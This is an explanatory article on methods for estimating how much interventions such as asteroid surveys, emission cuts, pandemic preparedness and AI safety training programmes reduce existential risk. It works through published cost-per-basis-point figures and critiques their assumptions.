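# Estimating how much an intervention reduces existential risk

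## What is being estimated and why no experiment can measure it

Existential risk is the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses most of its potential. Governments, charities and researchers try to lower it through projects such as tracking asteroids, designing protective equipment for pandemics, finding ways to feed people after a nuclear war, and training researchers to make artificial intelligence safer. Estimating the effect of such a project means putting a number on how much it lowers the risk, and usually on how much each unit of reduction costs.

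Few published estimates of how much a project reduces existential risk have been peer reviewed, and most of them assume the size of the reduction, which is the decisive number. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), one of the few published in a journal, presents its figures for the size of the danger as rough initial estimates and assumes that a $250 billion programme would cut biological risk by 1%. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), a simulation study, says that most work in the area relies on "heavy assumptions, simulations, or specialist opinions". *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, an essay on what preventing extinction is worth to people already alive, acknowledges that "a lot turns on the estimate for marginal 'x-risk reduction'."

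### Terms and units

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term existential risk in 2002. According to *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, his original definition covered two outcomes, the annihilation of intelligent life that originated on Earth and a permanent, drastic loss of its potential. A permanent worldwide dictatorship could count as the second even if everyone survived it. Extinction risk is narrower because it includes only the chance that no humans survive. Most of the calculations use extinction risk because it is easier to define and model. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, counts only extinction, partly because many of the estimates he criticises do the same.

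Shulman and Thornley use a lower threshold in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They consider global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. The choice of outcome greatly affects the estimate. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the existential risk from nuclear war over the next century at about 1 in 1,000 and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5%, fifty times higher. A programme that prevented one such war in ten would reduce the risk of war by half a percentage point, but it would reduce existential risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point if the wars it prevented were typical.

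The baseline risk is the probability of catastrophe over a stated period if the intervention does not happen. The figure means little without the period, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a failure-mode analysis, adds that a reader also needs to know the endpoint, the evidence and the assumptions about how people deploy the technology. Shulman and Thornley start from Ord's figures for the coming century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. They treat the three as independent and get a combined risk of 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. If every decade carries the same risk x, then 1 − (1 − x)^10 = 17%, and x is about 1.85%. An estimate of the reduction must also state its period, because a project that makes this decade safer may do nothing for the next.

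A fall from 10% to 9% is an absolute reduction of one percentage point and a relative reduction of a tenth. The two are easily confused in everyday speech. Thorstad points out that a "20% reduction" can mean a fall from 10% to 8% or one from 30% to 10%. The gap grows as the baseline risk shrinks. If the baseline is 1 in 1,000, a relative reduction of 1% removes 1 in 100,000, while an absolute reduction of one percentage point would be ten times the entire risk.

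Absolute reductions are usually tiny, so they have their own units. A basis point is 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. A microdoom is 1 in a million, so 100 microdooms make one basis point. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* estimates that one additional career in the field averts 49 microdooms, or about half a basis point, using models it describes as "extremely naive and simple".

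Cost per basis point is the money spent divided by the basis points of risk removed. A $10 million project that removes 2 basis points costs $5 million per basis point, averaged over the whole budget. A funder deciding on one more grant needs to know the marginal effect, which is what the next dollar or worker would add. This may be much smaller than the average effect if the project has already done its most useful work.

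### The general formula

Most direct estimates amount to some version of one product:

*reduction = baseline risk × share of that risk the intervention bears on × fraction removed if it works × chance that it works × share that would not have happened anyway*

Suppose a foundation has $50 million for a system that screens synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences, to reduce the risk of extinction from an engineered pandemic this century.

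| Factor | Invented value | Running product, in basis points |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | 1% | 100 |
| Share of that risk that runs through ordered DNA | 30% | 30 |
| Fraction of that share that screening removes if it works | 10% | 3 |
| Chance that it works | 20% | 0.6 |
| Share that would not have happened anyway | 50% | 0.3 |

The project reduces existential risk by an expected 0.3 basis points, or 30 microdooms. At a cost of $50 million, that is about $167 million per basis point. There is an 80% chance that the system fails and doesn't reduce the risk at all.

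Each factor has to be conditional on the ones above it. The 10% is a fraction of the risk from ordered DNA, so someone who read it as a tenth of all biological risk would be off by a factor of more than three. Errors also multiply. Doubling all five values, to 2%, 60%, 20%, 40% and 100%, lowers the cost to about $5 million per basis point, while halving them raises it to about $5.3 billion. These costs differ by a factor of about a thousand, yet a reasonable person could hold either set of values.

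The formula also leaves out backfire, the possibility that an intervention raises the risk its backers wanted to lower. For instance, a screening system might show an attacker which sequences are worth disguising. If the hypothetical project has a 5% chance of adding as much risk as success would remove, the net chance of helping drops from 20% to 15%, and the cost rises to $222 million per basis point.

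The last row concerns the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the project. A value of 50% means an even chance that somebody else would have built the same system. Evaluators of ordinary charity work can often check such a guess against a comparison group, but checking it is much harder when the outcome is extinction.

### Why nobody can run the trial

Medical researchers measure a treatment's effect by giving it to one random group and withholding it from another. For extinction risk, the forecaster NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, rates randomised trials as impossible because nobody can create several worlds and treat only some of them. Even if someone could, distinguishing a 1% risk from a risk 0.3 basis points lower, at the error rates customary in medical trials, would require observing roughly 170 million Earths in each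 group for a century.

History doesn't provide the missing data either, at least for man-made dangers. Shulman and Thornley note that no catastrophe of the size they consider has ever happened, so they have no frequencies to count. They rely on published estimates, which draw on near-misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, statistical extrapolation and trends in technology. Survival is also weak evidence that a project worked. If the baseline risk is 1%, humanity has a 99% chance of surviving the period even if the project achieves nothing.

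A trial would also not show how to divide the credit. Suppose that two foundations each pay half of the hypothetical $50 million, and that half the money alone would accomplish nothing. If either foundation withdrew, the whole reduction of 0.3 basis points would be lost. Each can therefore truthfully report 0.3 basis points for $25 million, or about $83 million per basis point, although together they bought only 0.3 basis points, not 0.6. *Shapley values* (2019), an essay on this kind of double counting, also describes the opposite case, in which Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus. If either man had not done so, the world would still have had calculus from the other, so the counterfactual impact of each is zero.

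The essay's remedy is the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for sharing credit among contributors. Each contributor's share is the average amount they add when they join, taken over every possible order of joining, and the shares always sum to the total. Each foundation adds nothing if it joins first and 0.3 basis points if it joins second, so each gets credit for 0.15. The cost to each is then $167 million per basis point, the same as for the project as a whole. Newton adds all of calculus if he joins first and nothing if he joins second, so he gets half the credit.

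The calculation is difficult because it requires knowing what every subset of the contributors would have achieved alone, and the number of subsets doubles with each new contributor. Two foundations have 4 subsets, and twenty have more than a million. For extinction, each of those outcomes is a probability that nobody can observe. NunoSempere therefore calls the method "even more impossible" than a trial. His very rough substitute is to scale an estimate down in proportion to the number of people, or of steps, on which the result depends.

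Evaluators can test intermediate outcomes, such as whether a law passes or whether somebody changes career. NunoSempere suggests comparing fellowship applicants just above the bar for admission with those just below it. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters develops this into a full regression discontinuity design. AI safety training programmes reject most of their applicants and give them numerical scores. Near the cut-off those scores are largely noise, so the people on either side should be similar. An evaluator could take the old scores, look up who was working full-time on AI safety eighteen months after the decision, and estimate the effect of admission from any jump in that share at the cut-off. Thomas-Walters audited 17 programmes and found that none had published any comparison group. Those that discussed what would have happened without the programme had asked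 their own participants.

The design has limits, several of which Thomas-Walters concedes. Cohorts are small (LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people, ARENA 30), so the programmes would have to pool their data. The answer would also hold only for borderline applicants. One commenter, who has worked with the training programme ML4Good, wrote that it runs mostly for its three best participants, and no narrowly rejected applicant resembles them. Thomas-Walters thinks the strongest applicants are also the most likely to have entered the field anyway, so the programme may make the most difference for borderline applicants. Another reader proposed a real randomised trial, with a lottery among the best applicants for a single round. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a research fellowship, objected that its volunteer mentors choose their own fellows and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. His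 objection counts against a lottery but hardly applies to a study of old application scores.

Even a clean result would show only how many people entered the field because of the programme, which is just part of the formula. An evaluator would still have to ask employers whether those jobs would otherwise have gone to somebody just as good. Any estimate of how much one more researcher lowers the chance of extinction would still be a guess.

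### Four kinds of number

Nobody can observe the reduction in existential risk itself, so much of the literature reports related quantities, which readers easily confuse with one another.

The most common estimate is of the size of a risk, such as Ord's 3% for engineered pandemics. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth* takes risk estimates from a forecasting tournament and calculates what a relative reduction of 1% would be worth to the US government. The dollar figures are large because the risks are large, and the calculation doesn't depend on whether anybody knows how to achieve the reduction.

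The formula estimates an intervention's effect, which is the fall in probability that it causes. NunoSempere's guess that the AI safety community has lowered existential risk by between 0.01% and 2% is an estimate of this kind. The gap between two conditional forecasts, which are probabilities people give on the assumption that some event or policy happens, can also estimate this effect. For example, if forecasters hypothetically put the probability of extinction at 5.0% if a treaty fails and 4.9% if it passes, the implied effect is a reduction of 10 basis points. That holds only if the treaty itself causes the difference, rather than just being a sign of a calmer world in which the risk was already lower.

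A funding threshold is the most a funder is willing to pay to reduce existential risk by one basis point. *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off against a 0.01%* asked effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good, for their thresholds. A funder can use a threshold to rule out projects before anyone has estimated their effects. Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids this century at about 1 in a million, or a hundredth of a basis point, so a funder who would pay $100 million per basis point should value eliminating that risk at $1 million at most. But this threshold is not evidence that any project can reduce risk by a basis point for $100 million.

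Economists often assume the size of the reduction. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* calculates the benefit of halving all non-natural catastrophic risk over the next hundred years, but the halving is a modelling choice that doesn't correspond to any particular policy. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes as a baseline that spending one year's entire GDP would eliminate 50% of a country's avoidable AI risk. He also varies this share between 0 and 99%, a range wide enough to suggest that the true value is almost unknown. His model implies that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile in most scenarios. This result isn't evidence that the spending would work, because Jones assumes how effective it would be.

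## Calculating from known frequencies: asteroids and climate change

Asteroid impacts are one of the few dangers whose baseline risk comes from a record of past events. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* (2016), a calculation by a group that studies the future of AI, takes its average intervals from a 2010 report on planetary defence. An object 140 metres across hits the Earth about every 30,000 years, one a kilometre across about every 700,000 years, and one 10 kilometres across, roughly the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs, about every 100 million years. The chance of a 10-kilometre impact is therefore about 1 in 100 million each year, or 1 in a million each century. If such an impact were certain to kill everyone, the baseline extinction risk would be one microdoom per century, or a hundredth of a basis point.

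Other sources give similar frequencies. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, uses 1 in 1.5 million per century, and an article in Big Think gives 1 in 200 million per year, which is 1 in 2 million per century. A factor-of-two disagreement is tiny for this subject. The other terms in the formula are much less certain and cause most of the differences between the estimates below.

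### Matheny's calculation

Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, used asteroids as his worked example. The calculation starts from a risk of 1 in a million per century and assumes that a system for detecting and deflecting asteroids would halve it. The reduction is therefore 1 in 2 million, or half a microdoom. He then needs a value for what extinction would destroy. If 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth at any time for the next 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* lasted, extinction would cost 1.6 × 10^16 years of life. The expected saving is

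*10^−6 × 0.5 × 1.6 × 10^16 = 8 × 10^9 life-years*

His result of $2.50 per life-year implies a total cost of $20 billion for 8 billion life-years. Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who reuse his figure for the length of the future in their work on pandemics, say his deflection system costs $1 billion. That doesn't fit his result, because $1 billion would work out to 12.5 cents per life-year.

In the common unit, spending $20 billion to reduce existential risk by 0.005 basis points works out to $4 trillion per basis point. If the cost were $1 billion, the figure would be $200 billion per basis point. This conversion leaves out the number of life-years at stake, which is why the same purchase can look like a bargain at $2.50 per life-year and far too expensive at $4 trillion per basis point.

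The assumed halving is the weak step, because deflection was untested in 2007 and nobody has yet deflected an asteroid that was heading for Earth. AI Impacts and some later cost-benefit models adopted the assumption anyway.

### Annual cost and total cost

AI Impacts also assumed that the risk would be halved, as Matheny did, but used a different cost. The 2010 report had estimated that finding 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across, and testing a deflection, would cost $250 million a year. The baseline risk for the 86 years from 2015 to 2100 is 86 in 100 million. Half of that is 0.000043%, or 0.0043 basis points. A whole basis point is about 232.6 times as much, and multiplying $250 million by 232.6 gives the published result of $58.1 billion.

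That is an annual cost. Paying it for 86 years would come to about $5 trillion per basis point. Dividing the programme's total cost over the period, $21.5 billion, by the 0.0043 basis points it would remove gives the same result. This is close to the $4 trillion implied by Matheny's inputs, but the agreement provides little independent support because both calculations use the same frequency and the same halving.

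The cost estimate also doesn't match the extinction risk well. The 2010 report projected that the programme would need $250 million a year for a little under a decade, with spending falling after the deflection test. AI Impacts assumes the full amount every year until 2100. If ten years of spending were enough to protect the Earth until then, the cost would drop to about $580 billion per basis point. Much of the money would also go towards finding asteroids that could devastate a region but not end humanity, and AI Impacts concedes that counting all of it as spending on extinction risk overstates the cost. It also concedes that current technology may be unable to deflect an object large enough to kill everyone, which would make the estimate too low.

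### Newberry's estimate for surveys

Newberry, writing for the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, asked a narrower question: what did the money already spent on looking for asteroids achieve? Astronomers in the Spaceguard programmes have been tracking large near-Earth asteroids since the 1990s. He puts the total cost at about $600 million and multiplies three numbers:

- a 1 in 1.5 million chance that an object at least 10 kilometres across hits the Earth this century
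- a 1% chance that the impact causes extinction
- a 5% chance that advance warning lets people avert the damage, whether by deflecting the object or by surviving the impact winter

The product is 1 in 3 billion, or 0.0000033 basis points. At $600 million, that comes to $180 trillion per basis point.

Most of the gap between this and Matheny's figure comes from the 1% and the 5%. Matheny in effect uses 100% and 50%, so the two sets of assumptions differ by a factor of 1,000 before accounting for costs. Newberry has no strong evidence for his values either. He describes the 5% as a placeholder and both percentages as minimums. His caution about extinction seems reasonable, since people live in varied places and can store food, but that is no particular reason to choose 1% over 10%.

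His 10-kilometre cut-off may matter even more. Impacts by objects between 1 and 10 kilometres across are about 300 times as frequent as impacts by larger ones, at 1 in 5,000 per century, but his extinction estimate excludes them. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, they would contribute 30 times as much extinction risk as the larger objects do under his assumptions. With the same 5% chance of averting the damage, they alone would bring the cost down to $6 trillion per basis point.

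Newberry also does a calculation that leaves out extinction. He assumes that the impact of an asteroid 1–10 kilometres across would kill 1.9 billion people, and finds that the surveys cost about $31,600 per life saved. Governments routinely pay much more than this to save a life, so the surveys were worth the money even to someone who gives extinction no weight.

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use Newberry's estimate to argue that the effects of present actions on the far future matter most. They keep his 1% and 5% but count only the $71 million spent by 2012, and get a reduction of at least 5 × 10^−16 per $100. That is about $20 trillion per basis point, a ninth of the cost using Newberry's total. The earlier cut-off is defensible because the survey had already covered more than 99% of the sky for 10-kilometre asteroids by then.

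Newberry's calculation for the remaining work leaves out the 1% and the 5%. He puts the remaining risk at 1 in 150 million and the cost of removing it at $1.2 billion, and concludes that this would save future lives at just under $1,800 each. The equivalent figure for past surveys was $18,000, and it would be very odd if the last 1% of the risk were ten times cheaper to deal with than the first 99%. With both percentages restored, the cost is about $3.6 million per life, 200 times higher than for past surveys.

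Greaves and MacAskill's own result includes the two factors, and the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper gives the reduction as 1 in 300 billion. At a cost of $1.2 billion, that is $36 quadrillion per basis point, several hundred times the world's annual output. They still count the result as support for their thesis, because they multiply the reduction by an expected 10^24 future people.

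### Finding out and preventing

An asteroid that will hit the Earth in 2080 is already on course to do so, whether or not anyone has seen it. When astronomers track a large asteroid and find that it will miss, the estimated risk falls, but people are no safer than before because the asteroid's path hasn't changed.

The two kinds of reduction are easy to confuse in official figures. Open Philanthropy's *Asteroid detection*, a 2013 review by a large grant-maker, reports that in 2008 NASA expected asteroids to cause about 150 deaths a year on average, while a 2010 National Research Council report put the remaining figure at 91. No spacecraft had deflected an asteroid between the two estimates. *Defending Against Asteroids* (2005) similarly describes the Spaceguard Survey as "steadily reducing the threat", and treats deflection as a separate matter.

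A survey lowers the physical risk only in the unlikely case that it finds an asteroid on course to hit Earth, when the warning may let people avert the damage. Newberry's formula correctly accounts for this by multiplying the chance of an impact by the chance that detection averts the damage. If nobody could act on a warning, the second factor would be zero and the survey would prevent nothing, even though it had cut the estimated risk a hundredfold, from 1 in 1.5 million to 1 in 150 million.

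Treating that whole fall in the estimated chance of an impact as the survey's effect would give a much lower cost per basis point. The fall multiplied by the 1% chance of extinction is 0.000066 basis points. Dividing $600 million by this gives about $9 trillion per basis point, a twentieth of the $180 trillion that follows from Newberry's full formula.

Knowing whether an asteroid is on a collision course is still useful because it can save money. Greaves and MacAskill point out that most of the expected cost of asteroid defence is in detection, because nobody needs to pay for deflection or food stockpiles until a survey finds an object on a collision course. If the survey finds none, a funder's next dollar should probably go elsewhere. The reduction in risk, however, comes from detection and response together, since a deflection system can't be aimed without a survey.

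### Surveys and deflection tests up to 2026

Astronomers have very probably found every near-Earth asteroid of 10 kilometres or more. According to Newberry, they had tracked over 95% of those above one kilometre by 2021. Comets are much harder to find because they spend most of their time far from the Sun, so the surveys have done little to reduce the risk from them. Newberry puts the chance of a catastrophic comet impact this century at about 1 in 120,000, the same as for the remaining asteroids.

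The search has moved on to smaller objects. Congress told NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres across by 2020, and NASA is still well short of that target. In 2026 the news digest Improve the News reported a NASA warning that about 15,000 "city-killers" near the Earth had not been found. The Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile, which opened in 2025, and NEO Surveyor, a space telescope planned for 2027, should find many of them.

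The case for these telescopes rests mostly on local disasters rather than extinction. In a model by Asa Palley and colleagues, described by the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, asteroids of 500 metres or more pose less total danger than the far more numerous ones of 140 metres or less. This is partly because astronomers know where nearly all the large ones are. In the model, Rubin is worth its estimated $700 million if a life is worth more than $1.18 million, and adding NEO Surveyor for another $800 million is worthwhile above $3 million per life. A US road safety agency values a life at $14.2 million. An analyst who attributed the whole $1.5 billion to reducing extinction risk would therefore get a very misleading cost per basis point.

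Asteroid deflection has had one successful test, in 2022, when NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into an asteroid moon about 150 metres across. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) reports that the collision changed the moon's speed by 2.6 millimetres per second and its orbital period by 33 minutes. With years or decades of warning, a similar mission could plausibly stop an object of that size from hitting the Earth.

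The test is much weaker evidence about preventing extinction. At the same density, a 10-kilometre asteroid has about 300,000 times the mass of DART's target. The same blow would change its speed by about 9 billionths of a metre per second, shifting it by less than 10 metres over a decade. Defending against such an asteroid would take vastly more force, or enough shelter and stored food for people to survive the impact. On this evidence, Newberry's 5% seems more defensible than Matheny's 50%, though DART doesn't establish either number.

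### Scaling down a climate risk

AI Impacts applied the same method to climate change, which has no record of past events to count. It starts from a model in Wagner and Weitzman's book *Climate Shock*. The model gives an 11% chance that the world warms by at least 6°C if greenhouse gases reach the equivalent of 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and a 1.2% chance if they reach only 500. Staying at the lower level would cost $1.2 trillion to $3.1 trillion a year until 2100.

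Warming of 6°C isn't the same as extinction, so AI Impacts borrows a rough estimate from the Global Challenges Foundation, which gave climate change a 0.01% chance of an "infinite impact", an outcome close to extinction, over 200 years. It then assumes that this chance would fall by the same proportion as the chance of 6°C of warming, which drops by 89%, from 11% to 1.2%. The published reduction in the chance of an infinite impact is 0.0088 percentage points, or 0.88 basis points.

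Writing the risk out in full shows what the scaling step requires:

*extinction risk = P(at least 6°C) × P(extinction if at least 6°C) + P(below 6°C) × P(extinction if below 6°C)*

Proportional scaling works if the part after the plus sign is zero and 6°C is equally deadly at both concentrations. Dividing the 0.01% risk by the 11% chance then implies that about 1 in 1,100 worlds with that much warming would end in extinction. But if half of the 0.01% came from milder warming, for instance through a war over food or water, and cutting emissions left that half unchanged, the reduction would be about 0.45 basis points and the cost would double. If extinction instead required far more than 6°C, the risk might fall by nearly 100%, but the cost would fall by only about 12%. So the scaling step is more likely to make emission cuts look too cheap than too expensive, provided that 0.01% is the risk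 at 700 parts per million.

AI Impacts doesn't tie the 0.01% to any concentration, so it may not be the risk at 700 ppm. If it were an average over two equally likely futures, one at 700 ppm and one at 500 ppm, the risk at 700 ppm would be 0.018% and the reduction would be 1.6 basis points. An error in the 0.01% itself could matter far more, since a true value of 0.1% would make emission cuts ten times cheaper per basis point. The risk estimate also covers 200 years, while the cost estimate stops at 2100.

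AI Impacts credits geoengineering with the same 0.88 basis points for only $1 billion to $10 billion a year. This is harder to accept, because the 0.88 comes from lowering the concentration of greenhouse gases from 700 to 500, and the cheap form of geoengineering reflects sunlight without lowering that concentration. AI Impacts also warns that the technique carries its own risks, especially if governments manage it badly.

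### Cost per basis point

The totals below add up each year's cost without discounting. AI Impacts gives only annual costs because the choice of discount rate is contentious. Discounting at 5% a year would reduce the cost of its asteroid programme from $5 trillion to about $1.1 trillion per basis point. The asteroid costs per basis point are also extrapolations, because the total risk from asteroids is far smaller than one basis point.

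| Estimate | Total cost | Basis points removed | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny: detection and deflection, one century | $20 billion (implied) | 0.005 | $4 trillion |
| AI Impacts: detection and deflection, 2015–2100 | $21.5 billion | 0.0043 | $5 trillion |
| Greaves and MacAskill: asteroid surveys to 2012 | $71 million | 0.0000033 | about $20 trillion |
| Newberry: asteroid surveys to 2021 | $600 million | 0.0000033 | $180 trillion |
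| Greaves and MacAskill: finding any remaining 10-kilometre asteroids | $1.2 billion | 0.000000033 | $36 quadrillion |
| AI Impacts: cutting emissions, 2015–2100 | $103–267 trillion | 0.88 | $117–303 trillion |
| AI Impacts: geoengineering, 2015–2100 | $86–860 billion | 0.88 | $98–977 billion |

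## Extending the effect of ordinary health measures: engineered pandemics

No plague has come close to killing everyone, so there is no historical frequency for extinction-level pandemics, and nobody has tested a defence against one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie instead start with a World Bank figure for the share of pandemics that better health systems would prevent. They cut it sharply to allow for pathogens engineered to defeat medicine, then apply the result to three estimates of the baseline risk.

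### The formula

*cost per life-year = C / (N × L × R)*

C is the cost of the programme, which they put at $250 billion for a century. N is the number of events expected in that century, which for extinction is simply the baseline risk. L is the number of life-years that each event would destroy, and R is the relative reduction that the money buys. They take L from Matheny but round his 1.6 × 10^16 life-years down to 10^16. With a baseline risk of 2% and a relative reduction of 1%, the calculation is

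*$250 billion / (0.02 × 10^16 × 0.01) = $0.125*

The cost per basis point again leaves out L, so it is unaffected by Thorstad's objection that other dangers may cut the future short anyway. A 1% cut in a 2% risk removes 2 basis points, so the programme costs $125 billion per basis point. Because L is the same for all three baseline risks, $1 per life-year converts to $1 trillion per basis point in each case.

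### Three baseline risks

The 2% comes from an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks. Participants gave a median estimate of 2% for the chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100, and 0.05% for a natural pandemic. The survey has the advantage of asking about extinction directly, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider the answers subjective and unreliable. Nobody had tested the respondents' skill at estimating probabilities or corrected for who chose to answer.

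For accidents and misuse in pathogen research, Millett and Snyder-Beattie use a 2015 risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Gryphon put the chance that an accident in an American laboratory starts a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie double this to include deliberate misuse, then multiply it by four because they assume the United States does a quarter of the world's relevant research. That gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year. They assume 1 in 10,000 of these pandemics leads to an existential catastrophe, so the existential risk over a century is 0.016 to 0.8 basis points.

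Their last estimate extrapolates from past terrorism and war with a power law, a curve on which events become rarer by the same factor each time their size grows tenfold:

*P(at least x deaths) = x^−a*

Earlier studies estimated the exponent *a* at about 0.5 for terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, so attacks become about three times rarer with each tenfold rise in deaths. The chance that an attack kills at least 5 billion people is then (5 × 10^9)^−0.5, or 0.000014. If there is one attack a year and a tenth of attacks on this scale lead to extinction, the extinction risk is 1.4 basis points per century.

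The exponent for war is 0.41, and about 1 war in 10,000 would kill 5 billion people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that a new war starts every two years, that biological weapons are responsible in a tenth of these extreme cases, and that a tenth of those end in extinction. This gives an extinction risk of 0.5 basis points per century.

| Source of the baseline risk | Risk per century, in basis points | Basis points removed | Cost per life-year | Cost per basis point |
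|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey: engineered pandemics | 200 | 2 | $0.125 | $125 billion |
| Survey: natural pandemics | 5 | 0.05 | $5 | $5 trillion |
| Pathogen research: high estimate | 0.8 | 0.008 | $31 | $31 trillion |
| Pathogen research: low estimate | 0.016 | 0.00016 | $1,600 | $1,600 trillion |
| Power law: terrorism | 1.4 | 0.014 | $18 | $18 trillion |
| Power law: war | 0.5 | 0.005 | $50 | $50 trillion |

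The two ends of each published range describe separate dangers rather than uncertainty about one risk, so the risks should be added. Millett and Snyder-Beattie give $0.125 to $5 per life-year under the survey, where the ends refer to engineered and natural pandemics. The ends of the power-law range refer to terrorism and war, whose risks add up to 1.9 basis points. With that total, the programme costs about $13 trillion per basis point of risk reduction.

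Greaves and MacAskill reuse these estimates in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They leave out the survey because of its flaws and take the geometric mean of the other two, which gives a risk of 1 in 22,000. Cutting that risk by 1% lowers it by 1 in 2.2 million, the figure in the Global Priorities Institute's summary. The cost is $55 trillion per basis point.

A geometric mean keeps the largest figure from dominating, but a funder who wants the expected reduction needs an ordinary average, weighted by how much they trust each estimate. If the survey's 2% gets a weight of 10% and the 1 in 22,000 gets the rest, the average risk is about 0.2% and the cost drops to $1.2 trillion per basis point. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that ordinary averaging would help their argument. Millett and Snyder-Beattie similarly argue that doubt about a very low estimate usually raises the expected risk,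 because the true risk can be much higher than the estimate but hardly any lower.

### The World Bank's 20%

The cost and the effect size are both based on the World Bank's *People, Pathogens and Our Planet* (2012), a study of what it would take to bring disease control in 139 developing countries up to international standards. World Bank staff estimated that this would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie treat this as a five-year programme, assume that maintenance would be cheaper afterwards but that the system would need occasional upgrades, and estimate a total of $250 billion over a century.

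The World Bank expected similar spending to continue after the first five years. Spending at that rate for a century would cost $190 billion to $340 billion, so $250 billion is a reasonable figure. Greaves and MacAskill call this the extreme upper end of the likely cost, which is hard to reconcile with the World Bank's numbers.

There is much less evidence for the effect size. Millett and Snyder-Beattie write that the World Bank "suggests" these measures would prevent at least 20% of pandemics, but the World Bank had only assumed the 20%. Its staff calculated the return on the investment if it prevented 20%, 50% or 100% of the expected losses. They used the lowest figure to show that the spending would be worthwhile even then, with a return of at least 14% a year. They considered 50% plausible, but that was also an assumption.

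Later publications have not settled the matter. The World Bank (2021) cites an annual return of 86%, which matches the 2012 scenario in which the higher level of spending prevents every severe pandemic. Sharma and colleagues, in *Investing in Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness, and Response*, point out that COVID-19 cost far more than previously forecast. That strengthens the economic case for prevention but doesn't show what share of pandemics the money would prevent.

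The World Bank's programme was also designed for a different problem, controlling diseases that pass from animals to people, ideally by catching them while they are still in animals. About 45% of the money would go to animal health, 41% to human health and the rest to joint planning and communication. A virus that escapes from a laboratory or is released by a terrorist would not first appear in farm animals, where a vet might notice it. Millett and Snyder-Beattie reply that fast detection, social distancing and treatment of symptoms help whatever the origin of a disease. This is a fair point about the spending on human health, but it applies only weakly to much of the rest.

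### From 20% to 1%

Millett and Snyder-Beattie keep the 20% for ordinary bioterrorism and biological warfare but cut it to 1% for extinction, because anyone who built a pathogen capable of killing everyone would probably have designed it to overcome medical countermeasures. That is a good reason to go below 20%, but it doesn't explain why they chose 1% rather than, say, 0.01%. Under the survey's 2% risk, the cost per basis point would be $6.25 billion if the programme removed the full 20% of the risk and $12.5 trillion if it removed only 0.01%.

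It also doesn't apply to natural pandemics, which nobody designs. Millett and Snyder-Beattie still use 1% for those, which makes reducing the natural risk look 40 times more expensive than reducing the engineered one. With the 20% restored, reducing the natural risk costs $250 billion per basis point, only twice as much as reducing the engineered risk.

### The 1-in-10,000 chance

The pathogen-research estimate depends on the assumption that 1 in 10,000 pandemics from such work becomes an existential catastrophe. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the figure "somewhat arbitrary" and intend it to be very conservative. Historical data can't provide a better one, because it would take about 3,000 pandemics without an extinction to rule out a chance of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, and even those would be weak evidence about human-modified pathogens.

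There is some evidence that disease can kill nearly everyone in a particular place. The Western Abenaki, a Native American people, lost 98% of their population after contact with Europeans, and disease appears to have wiped out a species of rat on Christmas Island. But the worst collapses among Native Americans often involved several diseases at once, in people with no immunity to any of them. To kill everyone, a single pathogen would also have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and outlast any attempt to isolate the sick.

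A chance of 1 in 100 would cut the cost to between $310 billion and $16 trillion per basis point. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Snyder-Beattie himself put the chance of catastrophe after a release of mirror bacteria at more than 10%. That is over a thousand times the 1 in 10,000, but mirror bacteria don't exist yet and would be much more dangerous than a modified flu virus. They would be built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses, so the immune systems of people, animals and possibly plants might fail to recognise them.

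Changing this number can't always reconcile the pathogen-research estimate with the survey. At the low end, laboratories would start only 0.016 pandemics per century on average. Even if every one ended humanity, the risk would be 1.6%, still below the survey's 2%. The respondents were presumably also worried about biological weapons, which the research estimate includes only if somebody misuses the research itself.

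### The power law beyond its data

Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite records of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014. Only one of these, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed anyone, and it caused five deaths. Extending the curve from 5 deaths to 5 billion means extrapolating by a factor of a billion.

The curve fits badly even for much smaller attacks. It implies that a tenth of attacks kill at least 100 people, so about four of the 42 incidents should have been that deadly, but none was. This is partly because the formula assumes every attack kills at least one person, when only one of the 42 incidents killed anyone. Counting only that incident lowers the rate from one attack a year to one every 42 years, and raises the cost for terrorism from $18 trillion to about $750 trillion per basis point.

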